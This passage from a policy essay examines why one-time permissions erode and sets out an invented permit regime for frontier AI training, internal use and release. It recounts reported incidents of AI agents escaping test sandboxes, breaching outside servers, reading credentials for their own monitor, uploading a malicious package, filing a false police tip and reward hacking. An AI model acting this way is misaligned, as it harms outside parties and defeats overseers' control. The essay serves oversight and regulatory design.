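Permissions can also weaken when everyone understands the danger. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan made in advance may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of its examples, a government that does not want houses on a flood plain would do best to promise never to build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this, so they build anyway.

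In the simplest version of the model, people choose an action *x* and the government later chooses a policy *π*. By then, *x* is fixed, so the government chooses the *π* that gives the best result from that point on. But people chose *x* partly by predicting *π*. A government that decides afresh ignores this effect of *π* on *x*, which the best advance plan would take into account. The two approaches give the same policy only if *π* has no effect on *x* or if changes in *x* don't affect the final result. The problem can arise even if the government is well informed and wants the best for everyone.

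The 2002 smallpox deadline fits this model fairly well. A firm date would have given researchers a strong reason to finish their most important work first. When the date arrived and the work was incomplete, extending the deadline seemed better than abandoning the work. Researchers who expected an extension had less reason to hurry, although there is no direct evidence that they worked more slowly.

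A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Making the promise is useful because it may persuade rivals and governments to adopt similar rules. If the company's safeguards later fall behind, the promise has already persuaded them or failed to, and pausing would only set the company back. Anthropic dropped its promise after governments moved slowly and its rivals kept developing AI, much as the model would predict.

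The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments". It notes that in 2025 several developers reported that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The commitments were therefore becoming harder to keep shortly before Anthropic weakened its own.

Most AI companies had promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitment to halt development if they could not make it safe enough. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. A commitment this vague can hardly erode, because a company that never shuts a system down has not broken it.

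A company gives up even more by pausing when it has competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose AI capabilities can grow faster than safety research. In the strategy it describes, a company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level, both pause when they are only slightly ahead of safety research, but both race when they are far ahead, which is when the danger is greatest.

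Kydland and Prescott's argument is limited by its assumption that people predict policy rationally. Whittaker (2001) found that if people instead form expectations from experience, a central bank that cares about its reputation has good reason to stick to its inflation policy. Challenge-trial researchers have a similar reason to obey their protocols, because they will need approval for later trials. Reputation is weaker protection if outsiders cannot see a breach, as with the experiments in Wuhan.

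The US halt on nuclear test explosions has lasted since 1992, even though presidents could end it. One likely reason is that the halt still serves American interests, since new tests would probably help rivals catch up. A commitment is more likely to last if the country or company that made it would still choose it today.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a strict rule against bailouts would leave innocent flood victims without help. If the Assembly had enforced the 2002 deadline, research with live smallpox virus would have ended 16 years before US regulators approved the first drug for the disease.

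### When good results justify easier approval

Making approval easier is not erosion if experience has shown that an activity is safer than reviewers feared, and in that case they should do it. But a run of safe results is often weaker evidence of safety than people think.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. According to Allinson, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99^24) by Feynman's estimate and almost 100% by the managers', so the safe flights gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate. It takes about 300 similar acts in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk of each is below 1%.

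Reviewers can learn faster from measurements than from a count of disasters. Feynman compared the shuttle's seals to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and it would be wrong to claim a safety factor of three. Likewise, the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so every eroded seal was evidence against the design, even if the crew came home safely.

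The COVID-19 trial's safety board reviewed results from the first ten volunteers before letting researchers stop giving early doses of remdesivir. Japan, by contrast, increased its whaling target before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the first programme, so it could not have learned from that review.

The smallpox case is harder to classify. The mpox outbreak was a reasonable argument for more research, but the Assembly had not said what results would be enough to end the programme.

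A good safety record can also mislead reviewers if their own precautions produced it. Sedlar and colleagues describe a theory in which organisations begin cautiously and have few accidents, then see their precautions as wasteful and remove them. After the AEC tightened its reviews, leaks from underground nuclear tests fell to a tiny fraction of the Baneberry release. This was a reason to keep reviewing each shot, because the leaks might have returned if the reviews had stopped.

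### Do one-time permits really tend to erode?

We cannot estimate from these cases how often permissions erode, because they are not a random sample. Several are famous because something went wrong or because countries argued about them for decades. A permit that works as intended, like WHOI's permit for its ocean experiment, attracts much less attention, so the overall rate of erosion is probably lower than the rate among these cases.

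Even these cases offer plenty of evidence against a steady decline. UK ethics committees approved four COVID-19 challenge trials one protocol at a time. The pathogen panel opposed the enhancement work in two of the four projects it reviewed, and the government's rules became stricter in 2026. Kennedy's rule for atmospheric tests was tighter than Eisenhower's approval of whole series. A treaty then ended US tests in the atmosphere, and a moratorium ended the rest. The Assembly banned genetic engineering of the smallpox virus after WHO's advisers had supported such work.

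However, controls often tightened only after a shock. The AEC strengthened its reviews after Baneberry, and the US government paused pathogen research after the bird flu controversy and a series of laboratory accidents. Sedlar and colleagues cite an observation that departures from safety procedures tend to grow as time passes since the last accident. These examples suggest that controls often loosen gradually and then tighten suddenly. This pattern is tolerable if the first accident is small, but not if it could be catastrophic.

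The evidence suggests that a one-time permission is most likely to erode when its holder judges its own compliance, when harm is slow or hidden, or when inaction extends it. Its limits are more likely to hold when an independent party sees the results and must approve the next step, and when the applicant will need approval again. Challenge trials have all these protections, while Japan's whaling had almost none.

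It is hard to tell which of these protections matters most. Challenge trials are also small and slow. If researchers could run hundreds a year, ethics committees might face the same pressure as the presidents who approved nuclear tests. The UK's record with COVID-19 trials is short, since the first received approval only in 2021. By comparison, 16 years passed between Kennedy's rule for single tests and the yearly programme that the Joint Chiefs supported in 1977.

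## What a permit for one training run or one release would need

The safety board for the Oxford COVID-19 trial saw the results before each dose increase, and a regulator could supervise an AI training run in much the same way. But frontier models differ from viruses and bombs in ways that limit what a permit can achieve. In 2026, several models also broke into outside systems during testing, before a release permit would have applied.

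### Where the precedents fit badly

The doctors who ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial knew from millions of ordinary cases roughly what the virus would do to a healthy 25-year-old. A developer has no such record for a model it has not yet trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually approve particular training runs in advance, but accepts that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment. A reviewer therefore cannot safely approve a whole run based on a forecast, but could still approve it in steps, since each step produces a model that someone can test.

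People can copy a model's weights indefinitely, so pathogens are a closer precedent than nuclear tests. For both models and pathogens, the reviewer has to decide before copies get out.

Models also change constantly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, whereas the virus strain that an ethics committee approves stays the same throughout the trial. The UK rule that researchers must bring substantial amendments back to the committee would suit AI too, but regulators would have to define "substantial" for software.

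AI companies have more reason to race each other than challenge-trial teams do. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many people think models with public weights are three to six months behind the best closed ones. If so, refusing one company's release might keep a dangerous capability from the public for only half a year, unless the same rule covered the developers trailing that company. Nuclear treaties are a more helpful precedent for restraining competitors, because other countries could estimate the size of an underground test from its seismic waves. A limit on computation would likewise be easier to check than a promise to be careful.

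The biggest problem with applying a one-time permit to a release is that a single decision allows countless uses. If each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a disaster, and people hold a billion conversations a day, the chance of at least one disaster on the first day is about 63%. No reviewer can examine those conversations one by one. Permission to offer a model as a service should therefore expire and require renewal, so that the reviewer can consider what has happened since the release.

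### Harm during testing and internal use

OpenAI had two warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was testing whether AI agents, models that act through software tools, could exploit security flaws. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents using the board to move through the network. Staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

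The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The agents also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alarm.

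OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model the company used only internally. A law requiring permission only for release might never have applied to this model, and Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as they use them, so there may be more such models.

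OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

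The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates models for the British government, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default. A permit system would rely on testers like these, so its safety conditions would need to cover them as well as developers.

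In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip system marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

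Anthropic believes the October cases had minimal real-world impact. Haiku 4.5 was also an older, smaller model already on sale, so a permit for new frontier models would not have prevented the false tip.

The incidents are strong evidence for controls before release, but weaker evidence that those controls have to be permits. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an ordinary security rule could require that. California's law on frontier AI takes a lighter approach than a permit. Ziosi (2026) describes it in *Trust but Verify* as letting companies design and disclose their safety practices while public bodies check the companies' claims.

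The OpenAI case is harder to solve with a security rule alone. The agents escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, and staff who saw the warnings let the test continue. A permit could have helped by requiring the test to stop after the June alarm until someone outside the project approved a restart.

### Which step needs permission

The main decision should come before a model's first internal use, including any test in which it can act through tools. By then, the model can be examined, but it has not yet started writing the company's code or helping to build its successor. If a legislature would accept only one permission for closed models, it would be most useful here.

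Starting a training run needs a narrower permit, based on whether the developer can contain the model, protect its weights and stop the run in time. The risk begins before training ends. According to Sabin, agents in one OpenAI training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

Releasing a model needs a separate decision from training it, because outsiders may misuse a model that careful staff can handle safely. Publishing the weights needs its own decision because it is irreversible.

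### Operator licences and single experiments in US biosecurity

Asking a company to prove that its buildings and staff are secure before every training run would waste time. The Federal Select Agent Program, the main US system for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins, avoids similar repetition by combining an operator licence with permits for single acts.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen must register with the federal government, and the registration lasts up to three years. Officials inspect the site, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory can then carry out most experiments without further approval. But it needs prior approval for a few especially dangerous ones, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it. It also needs approval to transfer a listed pathogen to another laboratory.

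The registration lets officials suspend all of an institution's work with listed pathogens, which is a much greater threat than a small fine. The CDC did this in 2007 to Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection and later paid $1 million. By comparison, the University of Wisconsin–Madison paid only $40,000 after one of its laboratories made drug-resistant bacteria without the required approval.

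*Catching Bugs*, a study by the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats the programme as a precedent for licensing AI during development, but warns against regulating by checklist instead of by risk. A computation threshold or a fixed set of tests could lag behind the science, as the pathogen list has. An AI regulator should therefore also be able to require a permit for a smaller run that looks unusually dangerous.

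An AI developer could similarly hold an operator licence covering its data centres, security and staff. It could train ordinary models under that licence but would need a permit for each frontier run. Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt such runs, each once or twice a year. Ten companies making two runs each would need 20 training permits a year, which a modest agency could handle. Developers would request permits for internal use and release much more often.

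### A worked example

The following permit is invented. Suppose the law requires permission to train any model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, and a licensed company applies to use 10^27. It has 100,000 chips that each average 10^15 FLOP a second, so the run will take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

| Part | Term of the invented permit |
|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One model, starting from random weights, with at most 10^27 FLOP including later training |
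| Referral | Required by law above 10^26 FLOP; the regulator can also call in smaller runs |
| Decision | The regulator decides within 60 days, with written reasons; a missed deadline does not count as approval |
| Conditions | No internet access, protection of the weights against theft, and no use of the model for company work |
| Stop conditions | Five successes in 100 attempts at a secret cyberattack exercise, any unauthorised contact with an outside system, or a test result more than five days late |
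| Expiry | When the run reaches 10^27 FLOP, or after 150 days |
| Monitoring | Outside evaluators test a copy of the model after every 10^26 FLOP, about every 12 days |
| Sanction | Halt, fine, loss of the right to use or release the model, and suspension of the operator licence |

The company submits a safety case with its application. Nobody can yet show that the model will behave well, so the safety case has to argue that the model will be contained. The company must give evidence that thieves cannot take the weights, that the model cannot reach outside systems, that the tests will detect dangerous abilities early enough, and that staff can stop the run. It also forecasts the model's abilities from smaller runs, so that evaluators will notice if the model is improving faster than expected.

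Protection against theft may be the hardest of these points to prove. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reviewers would need to inspect the results of such efforts, because the number of engineers does not show how secure the company has become.

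The evaluators need enough attempts to detect rare behaviour. In AISI's exercise, about 21% of runs went wrong. Five runs would have a 69% chance of revealing a problem that common, and 43 runs would almost certainly reveal it. But if only 1% of runs go wrong, 43 runs have a 35% chance of including a failure. Evaluators must also give each copy some extra training before testing it, because a half-trained model may have abilities it cannot yet use reliably.

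This testing takes a lot of computation. If the permit reserves 2% of the run's total for evaluators, they get 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Stop conditions should depend on what the model does, not only on how it explains its actions. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as a simulation. Network records would have shown the outside connections regardless of what the model wrote. The late-result rule addresses the problem with EcoHealth's grant, which let work continue while a report was missing.

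The permit should also set conditions for the tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task may look for a way around it. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits and use a live monitor to end any run in which the model breaks those limits.

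After finishing the run, the company needs a second permit to use the model internally. This permit lists the people and tasks allowed, requires logs and lasts six months. The list has to include contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling firms had obtained an access key through a flaw. Mythos Preview was among the models they could access for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

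A third permit, based on tests of the final model with its safeguards on, covers release as a service. It lasts a year and does not allow the company to publish the weights.

### Requests to stretch the permit

On day 93, with 80% of the run complete, the company asks for 40% more computation. It argues that the model is learning unusually fast and that stopping now would waste a promising run. But unexpectedly fast learning also means the forecast in the safety case was wrong, which gives the reviewer more reason for caution. The regulator should treat the request as a new application and compare it with the original case. Two successive 40% increases would give the model almost double the approved computation.

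The expiry date gives the regulator a second safeguard, because the permit ends after 150 days and the larger run would take about 162. Waiting need not destroy any work, since the company can finish the approved run, save the weights and resume later if the regulator agrees. The permit could allow a 5% margin for hardware failures, as long as the margin applied to the whole run and did not reset with each request.

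Next, the company trains a successor from the finished model with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP and says it is the same product with only 2% more training. But the content of later training can matter more than the amount. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than the original.

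The successor should therefore need its own permission for internal use. But a full review of every adjustment would overwhelm the regulator and discourage developers from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get advance approval for a plan of specified changes, along with the methods they will use to check them. An AI permit could likewise allow safety repairs and small updates if the model passed fixed tests afterwards, but new tools, weaker safeguards or a large rise in test scores would require another decision.

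Finally, the company asks to skip the remaining tests because a rival is about to release a similar model. Competition is normal in this industry, so accepting this reason once would mean accepting it almost every time. A serious cyberattack that the model could help stop would be a better reason. The regulator could then move the application to the front of the queue and allow a short list of defenders to use the model for 30 days, with full logging. The permission should end automatically, and neither the company nor the agency that wants to use the model should decide whether the emergency is real.

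### Why computation must include a model's ancestors

The company could also try to avoid the permit by dividing its 10^27 FLOP into 11 runs of about 9.1 × 10^25 each, all below the threshold of 10^26. Each later run would start from the previous run's weights. The final model could be much the same as one trained in a single run.

To prevent this, the regulator has to add up the computation in every run that contributed to the model:

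*C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

Here *C* is the model's total computation, and each *c* is the computation in one of the *n* runs in its ancestry, including the latest. The second of the 11 small runs would bring the total to about 1.8 × 10^26, so the company would need a permit before starting that run.

| How the company makes the model | FLOP in the latest run | FLOP over the whole ancestry |
|---|---|---|
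| One large run | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Eleven runs in a row | 9.1 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Fine-tuning the finished model | 2 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^27 |
| Training a small model on the finished model's answers | 5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^27 |

If the law counted only the latest run, it would require a permit in the first case and miss the other three. The small model in the last row inherits no weights, but it can gain much of its teacher's knowledge by training to imitate the teacher's answers, so the total should also include the computation used to produce those answers.

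Each run should count only once. Suppose two teams start from the same model, which took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and each adds 2 × 10^26 before they merge the results. The merged model's total is 10^27. Adding the two teams' totals would count the starting model twice and give 1.6 × 10^27. Earlier compute must also count when a model moves between companies, or a developer could lower its total by splitting a run with a subsidiary.

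Training that a developer discards should not count towards the limit. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after it noticed the model finding ways to earn rewards without doing the work. If discarded training counted, a developer near its limit would have a reason to keep a faulty version. Developers should still report discarded training so that inspectors can account for every hour of chip use.

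The regulator should count a teacher model among a new model's ancestors only if the developer deliberately used the teacher's answers or scores for training. Much of the internet now contains text written by AI, so a looser rule would link nearly every new model to earlier ones. A hospital that slightly adapts an approved model should not need its own frontier permit, so the original permit should state which changes customers may make.

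Even an accurate total of training computation is only a rough guide to danger. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^25 in four years. The regulator would therefore need the power to lower the threshold.

### Checking, halting and punishing

Inspectors can check a declared run by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the time they ran. If the company's 100,000 chips were busy for 160 days but the declared run needed only 116, the company would have to explain the other 44. Belfield proposes that data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports of chip use. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to respond in time may be working on an undeclared run. Auditors could use both methods without seeing what the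 chips were computing.

Checking where a model came from is harder, because a company could claim to have started from random weights when it had started from an older model. Inspectors could require the company to save versions of the model throughout the run, then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training to see whether one saved version leads to the next. Small differences between chips would prevent an exact match, so inspectors would have to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

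Inspectors also need access to staff and records. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This is a useful model for inspections, except that Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily. Under a permit, the regulator should choose the evaluators, and the developer should pay for their work through a fee that does not depend on their findings.

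Fines have to be large compared with the value of breaking the rules. Suppose that releasing a model two months early is worth $2 billion to a company and that the regulator catches half of all violations. The fine must then exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. The July text of the FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million a day for one violation, so a fine would take almost 11 years to reach that amount. Refusing permission to use an illegally trained model would be more effective, because it would remove the main reason for training it. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance.

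Even these penalties would not deter a team that believed its work was safe, so the regulator also needs the power to halt a run at once. A House bill introduced after the Hugging Face attack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In the invented permit, the run stops automatically when a stop condition is met, and the company can appeal to restart it. Someone outside the company should judge whether the alarm was false, because Anthropic found that its own human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments.

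False alarms would be expensive but affordable. At $2 per chip per hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day. A three-day halt would cost about $14 million, or 2.6% of the full run's cost, and it would cost less if the company could use the chips for other work. A quick appeal, perhaps within ten days, would limit the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated order.

Compute records would be much less useful if developers learned to spread a large run across many small sites. Belfield assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, visible data centres, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training or better algorithms removed that need. Inspectors would also have no authority over data centres in countries outside the system.

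### What a regulator cannot recall

A halt order can stop a company's chips and close its service, but it cannot retrieve stolen weights, erase research results the model has already produced or undo an attack on an outside company. The regulator can only limit further damage, for example by requiring the developer to warn victims immediately and keep the records they need. Victims should not have to work out for themselves who attacked them, as Hugging Face had to.

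The regulator has the least power over published weights, so the tests before publication should be the hardest. Users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards, so evaluators should remove them too, train the model further on dangerous tasks, and give it the tools an attacker would use. The reviewer should base the decision on the most dangerous version the evaluators can produce, and allow for attackers who will have more time and better methods.
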